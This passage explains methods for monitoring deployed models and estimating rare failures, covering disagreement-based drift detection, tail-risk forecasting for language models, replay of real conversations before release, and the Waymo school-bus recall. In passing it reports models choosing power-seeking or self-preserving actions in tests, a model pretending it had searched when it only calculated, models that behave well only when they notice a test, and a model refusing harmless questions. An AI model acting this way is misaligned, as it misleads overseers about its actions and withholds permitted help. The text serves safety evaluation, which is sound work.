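It repeats this for K alternatives (5,000 in the experiments) and keeps the largest rate, φ = max(d₁, …, d_K).

D3M sets its alarm threshold using held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but weren't used in training. It draws 1,000 batches from the held-out data, calculates φ for each, and sets the threshold at the value that only a share α of the batches exceed, for example 10%. Once the model is in service, D3M calculates φ for each new batch and raises an alarm if φ reaches the threshold. This needs no labels, and the operator doesn't have to keep the training data, which is useful when they are patient records.

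Take an invented example, in which a hospital's model predicts which patients will die within 14 days. Each batch has 20 patients and there are only three alternatives. On one held-out batch, the alternatives differ from the deployed model on 1, 3 and 4 patients, so φ is 4/20, or 20%. The hospital repeats this for 19 more batches. Of the 20 values of φ, 18 are 25% or lower, and the other two are 30% and 35%. With α at 10%, the threshold is just above 25%. The hospital then checks two new batches:

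| New batch (invented numbers) | Patients on whom each alternative differs | φ | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, with many more flu patients | 2, 4, 3 | 20% | No |
| First month of a ward for the very old | 5, 9, 6 | 45% | Yes |

A test for changed inputs might well have raised an alarm in January too.

D3M draws the alternative answers separately for each input, so at a temperature of 1, the chance that an alternative differs from the deployed model's answer is one minus the probability the model gives that answer. If that probability is 90%, about one alternative in ten will differ. The experiments on three of the four datasets used a temperature of 1, so in those D3M was in effect checking whether the model had become less confident than usual, and it would miss a model that is wrong and confident.

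### What the paper proves

The proofs cover an idealised D3M that answers yes-or-no questions. It picks the model that disagrees most with the deployed one, from all those in some family whose error rate under the original conditions is no higher than the deployed model's. That search is impractical for large families, so the real D3M samples at random. Nguyen and colleagues found that the sampling also produces models less accurate than the proofs allow, so the guarantees apply only loosely to the working version.

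Let ε_p be the largest disagreement on the old data and ε_q the largest on the new data. If no alternative disagrees more on the new data than on the old, the chance of a false alarm on one batch is at most

α + (1 − α) · O(exp(d − nε₀²)).

Here n is the number of training examples, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated a pattern the family of models can fit. The margin ε₀ is how far below ε_f an alternative's error on the training examples has to be. The extra term is small if there are many examples and the models are simple. With n = 50,000 and ε₀ = 0.05, nε₀² is 125, so (ignoring constants) d has to be well below 125 for the term to be small. Neural networks usually have a far higher VC dimension, so the formula guarantees very little for them.

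The paper also shows how many new inputs the monitor needs. If ε_q is greater than ε_p, and the operator accepts the same rate β for missed alarms as for false ones, the number is on the order of

m ≈ (d_p + ln(1/β)) / (ξ − 2ε_f)²,

where d_p is the VC dimension of the accurate alternatives and ξ is the largest rise in any one alternative's disagreement. A more accurate deployed model makes detection easier. If ξ is 0.30, reducing the model's error rate from 10% to 5% raises ξ − 2ε_f from 0.10 to 0.20, so the monitor needs about a quarter as many inputs.

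More inputs don't always help. If the model is poorly trained, the alternatives may already disagree so much on the old data that ε_q is no higher than ε_p, even though some of them disagree more than before. The detection rate then stays close to the false alarm rate, however many inputs the operator collects.

A bigger weakness is that disagreement can rise while the deployed model is still right. An operator would certainly call an alarm in that case false, but the guarantee against false alarms covers only changes in which no alternative disagrees more than before.

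The June 2025 version of the paper gives a condition under which more disagreement would prove a loss of accuracy, but no real change in the inputs can meet it. The condition requires disagreement to rise by at least 2κ, where κ is the most that the probability of any event can differ between the old and new inputs. Disagreement is one such event, so it can rise by at most κ. If κ is 10 percentage points, for example, the condition requires a rise of at least 20. The evidence that D3M ignores harmless changes therefore has to come from the experiments.

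### The experiments

Nguyen and colleagues first used three public datasets in which the model was known to do worse on the new data. One is used to predict heart disease, and its training patients came from Cleveland and Hungary while its new patients came from Switzerland and Long Beach. Another, CIFAR-10, consists of small photographs in ten classes, and its new data are from CIFAR-10.1, a later collection that closely resembles the original. The third, Camelyon17, contains images of lymph node tissue, and its new images came from a hospital that supplied no training data.

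The table gives the percentage of batches on which each method raised an alarm, for batches of 10 and of 50 inputs. Higher is better, and the target false alarm rate was 10%.

| Method | What it checks | Heart disease, 10 / 50 | Photographs, 10 / 50 | Tissue, 10 / 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box shift detection | The classifier's outputs, as in *Failing Loudly* | 13 / 46 | 7 / 12 | 16 / 87 |
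| Relative Mahalanobis | Distance from the training classes | 11 / 66 | 5 / 4 | 16 / 89 |
| Classifier two-sample test | Whether a second classifier can tell new inputs from old | 15 / 98 | 3 / 4 | 11 / 59 |
| Deep-kernel MMD | Distance between old and new inputs | 9 / 27 | 24 / 5 | 42 / 69 |
| H-divergence | Another such distance | 15 / 37 | 2 / 4 | 3 / 23 |
| Deep ensemble | Uncertainty of several separately trained networks | 13 / 64 | 33 / 68 | 14 / 82 |
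| Detectron | Disagreement, with alternatives trained for each batch | 24 / 82 | 37 / 83 | 97 / 96 |
| D3M | Disagreement, with sampled alternatives | 38 / 69 | 40 / 74 | 89 / 99 |

The results on the photographs are the strongest evidence for using disagreement. The new photographs look so much like the old ones that, with 50 images, the first five methods raised alarms about as often as they would by chance, while Detectron and D3M usually detected the problem. D3M is not clearly more accurate than Detectron, but while the service is running, it doesn't need the training data or have to train new alternatives, as Detectron does.

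D3M's results also varied a lot. For batches of 50 heart patients, the standard deviation across ten training runs was 33 percentage points. With batches of 200, D3M detected at least 99% of the changes on all three datasets.

These detection rates are probably too optimistic. Nguyen and colleagues tuned D3M's settings separately for each batch size, partly to get the highest detection rate, and an operator can't tune a monitor on a failure that hasn't happened yet. They also counted only runs with a false alarm rate below 10% on held-out data, and repeated the training until they had ten such runs. This selection is easier to defend, because a hospital could do the same check before launch and retrain the monitor if it failed.

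The hospital data came from GEMINI, a Canadian database of general medicine patients. The model used about 900 features to predict death within 14 days, and D3M checked batches of 200 patients with a target false alarm rate of 5%. In the first test, the model trained on patients from before 2018 and then scored patients from each half-year up to the end of 2021. Its accuracy hardly fell, even during the pandemic, which had led Michigan to switch off its sepsis alert. D3M raised few alarms, but Nguyen and colleagues report that several methods that measure distance between inputs often flagged these harmless changes.

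In the second test, the model trained on patients aged 18 to 52, and the new batches contained a growing share of patients over 85. The death rate was 0.8% in the younger group and 7.8% in the older one. Accuracy dropped sharply and D3M raised the alarm, but so did every other method. Checking the patients' ages would have been enough to detect the change. The two tests show that D3M can ignore a harmless change and detect an extreme one. They provide less evidence about whether it can detect a moderate decline that a hospital might overlook.

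D3M also works only with networks that developers can train by gradient descent and fit with the special last layer, so a hospital usually couldn't add it to a vendor's finished product. It doesn't yet work for a language model that classifies text by following a prompt.

Disagreement may be a poor signal for other kinds of model. Sá Neves, Lourenço and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles*, tested a related method on artificial data streams of 90,000 cases, with models that kept learning as cases arrived. It worked fairly well with neural networks but badly with decision trees. On one stream with abrupt changes, the method took 490 cases on average to detect a change with neural networks and raised no false alarms, while with trees it took 2,000 cases and raised 18 false alarms. A method that used labels took 57 cases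 and raised one false alarm, and one that used only inputs took 64 cases but raised 108. Sá Neves and colleagues think the method did badly with trees because trees learn mainly by adding branches and can't easily adjust existing ones.

### Failures that leave the inputs unchanged

D3M can't detect concept drift if the inputs stay the same. Suppose a new drug halves deaths from pneumonia, but doctors don't record the drug in any field the model uses. The model's predictions are now too pessimistic, but D3M's alternatives are the same as before, so φ doesn't change.

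No other label-free method would do better, because such methods calculate their alarms from the inputs and the model's outputs. If the inputs have the same distribution as before and the model hasn't changed, the outputs and anything calculated from them also have the same distribution. The chance of an alarm is then the same as when the model was working well. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves a version of this for monitors that use a model's predicted errors, and finds that they can't beat chance.

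*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) tested this on loan data by changing which borrowers defaulted while leaving their applications alone. In all ten time periods, every label-free measure had exactly the same value as before the change. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), fraudsters can also change their methods while keeping the overall mix of inputs the same, so monitors of this type miss the change.

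A label-free monitor can therefore detect a loss of accuracy only if the inputs also change. D3M's proofs make the stronger assumption that the right answer to any given input stays the same.

Even when the inputs do change, the alternatives can all make the same mistake. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) looked for cases in which models agreed on a wrong answer, using a score that needs no labels. Of the 10% of cases that the score ranked as most suspicious, 23% were false agreements, compared with 10% in a random selection. This is a useful improvement, but reviewers who checked only those cases would still spend most of their time on ones with nothing wrong.

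### Checking again and again

D3M's false alarm rate applies to a single batch, and an operator will check many. If each weekly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. At 10% a week, it is over 99%. The operator could keep the yearly chance to 5% by limiting each check to about 0.1% (5% divided by 52), but then each check would miss more real failures, and the 5% limit would cover only that year.

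Sequential tests solve this by adding up evidence over time. *WATCH* (2025) explains them as a form of betting. Suppose a model normally gets 10% of its answers wrong, and a gambler starts with $1 and bets on each answer. If the answer is wrong, her money doubles, and if it is right, she keeps 8/9 of it. As long as the error rate stays at 10%, she neither gains nor loses on average, because 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1.

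By Ville's inequality, the chance of *ever* multiplying the starting money by c in a fair game of this kind is at most 1/c. An operator who raises the alarm when the gambler reaches $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the system, even if he checks after every answer. If the error rate rises to 30%, the gambler's money grows by about 13% per answer and typically reaches $20 after about 24 answers.

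That bet needs labels, but another version bets only on how unusual each new input is compared with earlier ones. An alarm from this version means only that something has changed. It also assumes that the order of the cases carries no information under normal conditions. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines a case where this assumption fails because the model keeps adapting, which changes the scores the monitor relies on.

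*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), from JPMorgan, tries to detect only harmful changes by using estimates of the model's errors in place of the true errors. This again depends on the estimates staying reliable after the change. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), Zhang, Cai and colleagues object that the assumptions behind such methods are hard to check, and use a small number of true labels instead.

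The method has a second model, such as a language model, label a large number of inputs, then uses a smaller set of true labels to correct for its mistakes. Suppose the deployed model disagrees with the second model on 12% of 10,000 unlabelled inputs. On 200 inputs with true labels, it disagrees with the second model on 11% but is wrong on 15%. The second model's labels understate the error rate by about 4 points, so the corrected estimate is 16%. The corrected estimate is right on average however bad the second model is, though a bad one makes it noisier. The monitor raises an alarm when a cautiously low estimate of the current error rate is above a high estimate of the original rate plus a set tolerance. The operator chooses a limit on the chance of a false alarm, and that limit holds for as long as the monitor runs.

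Because the method uses true labels, it can detect the effect of the new drug in the hospital example if some of the labels are recent. It could still be slow, because Zhang and colleagues average the error rate over the whole time since launch. If a model has an error rate of 10% for 100 weeks and then jumps to 20%, the average takes another 25 weeks to reach 12%. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the alarm shouldn't go off before then, even if the operator has perfect labels. Restarting the average every few months would speed this up, but each restart would add another chance of a false alarm.

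## Estimating failures too rare to appear in testing

Monitors such as D3M check for a decline in performance after release. Developers also want to know, before release, how often a system will fail in ways that never came up in testing. A test might cover 10,000 cases, while people send language models billions of messages a day. A fault that affects one message in a million would probably not show up in the test, but it would occur about 1,000 times per billion messages.

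### What a clean test can rule out

If a developer runs n tests and each fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops below 5% once p is above roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. By the rule of three, 3/n is therefore a 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n tests with no failures.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%, which still allows up to 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The true number could be far lower, or zero, but the tests can't show that. The developer would need 3 million tests without a failure to bring the limit down to 1,000 failures in a billion uses.

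The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use and are independent of each other. If they aren't independent, the true limit is higher. Suppose the 10,000 tests are 100 questions with 100 rewordings each, and all the rewordings of a question pass or fail together. The developer then has only 100 independent tests, and the limit is 3%.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to establish how safe they are. Its benchmark is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on engineering.com. By the rule of three, showing that a car is no deadlier than this takes 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need over 12 years to drive that far. Measuring the death rate to within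 20% takes about 96 deaths, or nearly 9 billion miles at the benchmark rate.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that self-driving cars would have to be driven hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles to demonstrate their safety, so test driving alone can't establish it before release. Software updates make the problem harder, because miles driven with an old version are weaker evidence about the new one.

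### Many rare situations

Whether a developer can eliminate failures by continuing to drive and fixing each one as it comes up depends on how many kinds of failure there are. Koopman (2018), a safety engineer, compares two imaginary cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles. Both drive a billion test miles, and their developers then fix every kind of surprise they have seen.

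| | Car with 100 kinds of surprise | Car with 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Once in 100 million miles | Once in 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds seen | All, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after the fixes | With luck, no surprises remain | 1.01 million miles |

The second car is hardly safer after a billion miles of testing and a thousand repairs. In his blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warns that real roads may be like this. The numbers are invented, so they only show what could happen.

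Koopman (2026) counts even common situations as edge cases if training didn't cover them well enough. His examples include people dressed in yellow and a standing pedestrian travelling at 20 miles per hour, perhaps on an electric scooter.

A developer can estimate which of the two cars a real system resembles by using a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed from their wartime codebreaking. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is

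(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (total number of failures seen).

To see why, suppose we remove one failure at random from the log. If its kind appeared only once, the rest of the log contains no other failure like it. For Koopman's first car, almost every kind appears several times, so the estimate is close to zero. For the second, about 990 of the 1,000 failures are each the only one of their kind, so the estimate is 99%.

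Most real logs would fall somewhere in between. If a chatbot's log has 200 failures from a million conversations, and 30 kinds of failure appear only once, the chance that the next failure is of a new kind is 30/200, or 15%. Even if the developer fixes every known kind perfectly, about 30 failures per million conversations will remain.

The estimate assumes that failures occur independently and that the mix of failure types stays the same. One user who reports the same fault 50 times would make the log look more complete than it is. The result also depends on how narrowly the developer defines each type, because narrower definitions leave more types with a single example. A developer who has seen no failures can't use the estimate.

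### Unreliable answers to easy questions

Language models can also answer a question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 18 current models with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four that share a task but differ in details. Each model answered every question six times.

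The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, 16 answers in total. On this measure the same five models averaged 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92%. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91% on a single try to 63%, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions.

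In these results, GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would get all 16 answers to a question right only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It does much better because its errors are concentrated in a few questions that it almost always gets wrong, so asking it the same question again adds little information.

A developer learns much more by asking a slightly different question, because failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others in its group. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the groups with any failure had failures on just one of the four questions. A developer who has tested one version of a task therefore can't assume that the model will handle a close variant.

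People's sense of difficulty is a poor guide to where such failures will occur. The human volunteers did best on visual questions and worst on mathematics and reasoning, while the models did best on mathematics and worst on visual questions. Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects, made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, and more reasoning hardly helped with them. When Gemini 4 Carbon moved from low to high effort, its consistency score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical questions but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

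The error rates don't apply to everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The "easy" questions also weren't easy for everyone. Individual volunteers, working without tools, got 91% of the original questions right, below the best models' scores on a single try. Nobody measured how consistent the volunteers were.

### Forecasting from near misses

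A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how close the model came to failing. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to the open model Llama-3.1-8B. When the model gave only its most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

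*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, uses near misses in testing to forecast failures in deployment. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. If a model refuses a request 999 times out of 1,000 and complies once, the elicitation probability is about 0.1%. A developer can measure this probability for each query in a small test, then look at how quickly the highest values rise as the number of queries grows.

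The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which spreads out very small probabilities and is higher for more dangerous queries. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that, among the highest scores,

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

so that a plot of log S against the score is a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The score that one query in n will exceed is then −(log n + b)/a.

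The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the largest value approximately follows one of three types of distribution. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that gives this straight line. Jones and colleagues suggest that the Gumbel type applies here, by analogy with how language models improve with more training, but they do not prove it.

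In terms of the original probabilities, the line means that each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by the same proportion. Here is an invented example based on a test of 1,000 queries, in which the exponent shrinks by a quarter each time:

| Queries | Elicitation probability that one of them should exceed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶, or 1 in a million | Test |
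| 10,000 | 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about 1 in 32,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻³·⁴, or about 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻²·⁵, or about 1 in 340 | Forecast |

The test probably produced no harmful answers, but a million queries should include one that produces a harmful answer about once in 340 tries.

Jones and colleagues make three forecasts from the line. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above some threshold, such as 50%. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer if the model answers every query once:

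1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Aggregate risk can be high even when the risk from each query is low. If each of 100,000 queries independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude trained without safety restrictions wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, the researchers forecast how risky the worst query would be among up to 90,000. They tested two Claude models and the base models Anthropic had trained them from. They also forecast aggregate risk for up to 500,000 queries. They usually measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, because a model can calculate this without generating any answers.

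They also tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions, under 100,000 different system prompts (the instructions a company gives a model before users arrive). The table compares their method, which fits a line to the top ten scores, with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Each error is the factor by which a forecast was typically too high or too low.

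| What they forecast | Straight line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query, harmful sentence | 47 | 235 |
| Behaviour frequency, key word | 6 | 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk, harmful sentence | 19 | 330 |
| Worst system prompt, misaligned action | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned action | 11 | 12,500 |

The straight line is clearly better, but its typical error, a factor of 47, is still large. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of their worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Larger tests improved the results, and 86% of forecasts for 90,000 queries based on a test of 900 were within a factor of ten. The straight line underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates matter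 because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

In the most realistic experiment, which was smaller, the researchers sampled 100 or more answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained the key word. Forecasts for the worst query were typically off by a factor of 1.5, while assuming that deployment would be no worse than the test gave an error of a factor of 3. When the highest probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in deployment, the forecast was correctly above 50% three times out of four.

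Sampling this many answers takes a lot of computation, since 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries makes a million. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which they make by adjusting its internal activity. They correct for this by weighting each answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the unsafe version. Suppose 250 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original was 5,000 times less likely to give each of them. The estimate for the original is then (250/5,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original directly. They also found that harmless-looking changes to a request's wording could alter the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to another.

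Jones and colleagues suggest using their method after release too. An operator could track the highest elicitation probability seen so far and forecast how much longer the service can run at low risk. The forecast would give the operator a reason to pause before the first serious failure, though they didn't test this use of the method.

### When the forecasts are too low

The forecast is reliable only if the highest scores keep following the line and the test queries come from the same mix as the real ones. Users may change their behaviour after release, and attackers adapt to what the model refuses. The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, so forecasting for billions of queries means extrapolating much further. The line is also fitted to only ten points, so chance has a large effect on it.

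Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on more natural data. They used toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The method's forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven open models. In one example, which they picked to show a large error, a forecast for 2,050 prompts, based on a test of 250, was about 60 times too low.

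Their analysis gives two causes. The true tail may curve upward, so risk grows faster than the line, or deployment may contain a rare kind of query that the test lacks. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request, a test of a million prompts will probably include none, while ten billion real messages will include about 100. The ten highest scores in the test then describe only the common kinds of prompt. This is the problem of Koopman's second car, and a forecast based on the common kinds cannot account for the rare ones if their scores carry no information about them. The queries in the Anthropic experiments may have been easier to forecast because one model wrote all the queries for each substance from the same instructions.

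Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead, by training it until the forecast fits. In one run without safeguards, the forecast improved, but the highest chance that the model would leak a secret password rose from about 11% to over 50%. With safeguards that discouraged any increase in risk, training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts and by 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models are thought to have.

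### Replaying real conversations before release

Developers with an earlier model in service can use its traffic to test a new model more realistically. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers take recent ChatGPT conversations without identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use. After release, the researchers run the same check on real traffic to see whether the simulation predicted the model's behaviour correctly.

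OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, across several versions of GPT-5, the median forecast from simulated deployment was off by a factor of 1.5. When the frequency of a type of banned content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen for their difficulty, predicted it correctly in 7.

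A harder test for replay is whether it beats simply assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, replay's estimates were closer than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories but no better overall. Replay was more useful where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This happened in 11 categories, and replay came closer in 8 of them.

The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted that the rate would fall from 11 cases per 100,000 replies to 1.7, but it rose to 35. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live service, rather than to changes in what users asked, and say they have since fixed one such difference. When they replayed traffic from before calculator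 hacking first appeared, their automated search found it, so the method can also catch some new kinds of failure.

Models also rarely recognise replay as a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, but it recognised almost all of the conventional tests. Replay would therefore be more likely to reveal bad behaviour in a model that behaves well only when it notices a test.

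Replaying old conversations can still miss very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages, and a failure at that rate would occur 5,000 times in a billion messages. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has a 90% chance of missing it. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and correcting the estimate for the imbalance, much as Angell and colleagues do with answers. This wouldn't reveal a failure that depends on a new feature, because the old conversations took place before anyone had used it.

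## Waymo and stopped school buses: a failure introduced by an update

In autumn 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children to get on or off. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, carries passengers in several US cities. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash or its stop arm (a folding stop sign) is out, and to stay stopped. Waymo traced the behaviour to one of its own updates, which makes it a regression, and released a hotfix in November. Its cars still passed buses after that. A year later the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating whether the fix had worked.

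Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). At that rate, a mistake that happens once in a million miles would occur about twice a week.

### Waymo's two committees and the meaning of a recall

Two bodies inside Waymo made the main decisions. The Field Safety Committee handles problems that appear on the road and can order a hotfix or an operating restriction, as Waymo reports it did on freeways in 2026. The Safety Board decides whether to conduct a recall.

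In US law, a recall is a formal process for correcting a safety defect in a vehicle or its equipment, including software. The manufacturer has to report the defect to NHTSA, notify the owners and provide a free remedy. Waymo owned all 3,067 affected cars and had already updated them when it filed its report, so it had no owners to notify and nothing left to repair. The cars stayed on the road throughout. Waymo called the recall voluntary because NHTSA had not ordered it, but the legal duties are the same whether or not NHTSA orders a recall.

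The recall still put the defect, its cause and the date of the remedy on the public record. When a company fixes a fault in an ordinary update, outsiders may never learn what was wrong. The record also gave NHTSA something to check. If incidents continue, NHTSA can open a recall query, an investigation into whether the remedy was adequate, which can lead to a new or wider recall.

### How a change to one component activated an older rule

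Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the cause. The software has features that keep cars from holding up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. If the software determines that a car is blocking a bus, the car may move out of the way, which is sensible when a city bus is trying to pull out. These features had been in the software for some time without making cars drive past school buses in this way.

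On 20 August 2025, Waymo released a version of its driving software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. This version sometimes classified a car that was stopping for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

To see how this can happen, suppose (with invented numbers) that a car blocking a bus moves aside if it predicts a more than 50% chance that the bus is about to drive off. For a school bus that is loading children, the old prediction method gives 20%, so the car stays put. The new method is more accurate for city buses but gives 60% for the school bus, so the car drives on, even though nobody has changed the rule about moving aside.

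A developer who tested only the predictions might find that the new method was better on average and release it. To catch the fault, the developer would have to run the whole driving system through a stop at a school bus and continue the test until the system began to account for the car being in the way.

The hotfix changed the car's priorities so that staying stopped for a school bus now comes before getting out of another vehicle's way. In the invented example, the car would stay stopped whether the figure was 20% or 60%. This fix is more robust than correcting the prediction, because the next change to the prediction method shouldn't bring the fault back. But it doesn't stop a car from passing a bus when it hasn't recognised the flashing lights.

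### Eight weeks from the first event to the fix

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo releases the new version, which reaches most of the fleet in mid-September |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on before the stop arm is in |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events, find the cause and write a correction |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
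| 30 October | The Field Safety Committee chooses a hotfix |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the hotfix on all affected cars, in stages |
| 2 December | The Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |

Waymo's field monitoring detected the event of 22 September about a week after the new version had spread through the fleet. It is hard to identify a cause from one event, and Waymo recognised only later that this was the first of a series. The engineers found the defect after such events had become more frequent. The committee chose the hotfix 38 days after the first event, and the last car received it 18 days after that.

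Part of the delay came from testing the hotfix and releasing it in stages, which left some cars with the fault for up to 12 more days. Waymo gives no reason for choosing a hotfix over a rollback, which would also have removed the fault.

People outside Waymo also found the problem. On 22 September, the date of Waymo's first known event, someone in Atlanta filmed a Waymo car stopping beside a school bus and then driving around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. Waymo doesn't say whether this was the same event. A media report of the incident led NHTSA to open its investigation, and the agency judged it very likely that similar incidents had occurred.

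The Atlanta incident also prompted the Austin Independent School District in Texas to review its own footage. In 2024 the district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses to catch drivers who pass them illegally. Its bus drivers hadn't reported any problem with Waymo, according to an assistant police chief in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. But the cameras had recorded 19 passes by Waymo vehicles, about 1.5 a week over the period from 19 August to 14 November given in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

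These recordings gave Waymo an outside source of labels that didn't depend on its cars detecting their own mistakes. They also suggest that the update wasn't the only cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all between 25 September and 14 November, so at least 7 of Austin's 19 passes either had another cause or were missing from Waymo's count. Fixing the defect perfectly might not have prevented those 7.

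### The request to stop during school hours

On 5 November, the day the roll-out began, Waymo wrote to tell the district that software updates were in place to resolve the issue. The cameras then recorded five more passes. In one, a car drove on moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter of 20 November, called on Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had made deeper changes and could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The district took the five passes as proof that the updates weren't working. But all five happened before the roll-out ended on 17 November, so the cars involved may still have been running the old software. The passes are therefore weak evidence that the updates had failed, and better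 evidence that Waymo had reassured the district too early.

NHTSA took up the request. In a 24 November email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), who heads the agency's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating at those times, had a fix, and planned a recall. Waymo announced the recall on 5 December but would not suspend service. It said the software changes were sufficient and its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). Atlanta's schools made a similar request (Education Week, 2026).

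The restriction would have prevented most encounters with Austin's school buses, but Waymo would have lost more than eight hours of service a day, including both rush hours. The district had little leverage because its tickets were only $300 each, so 20 of them came to $6,000. NHTSA can impose much larger penalties, up to about $139 million just for failing to answer its questions.

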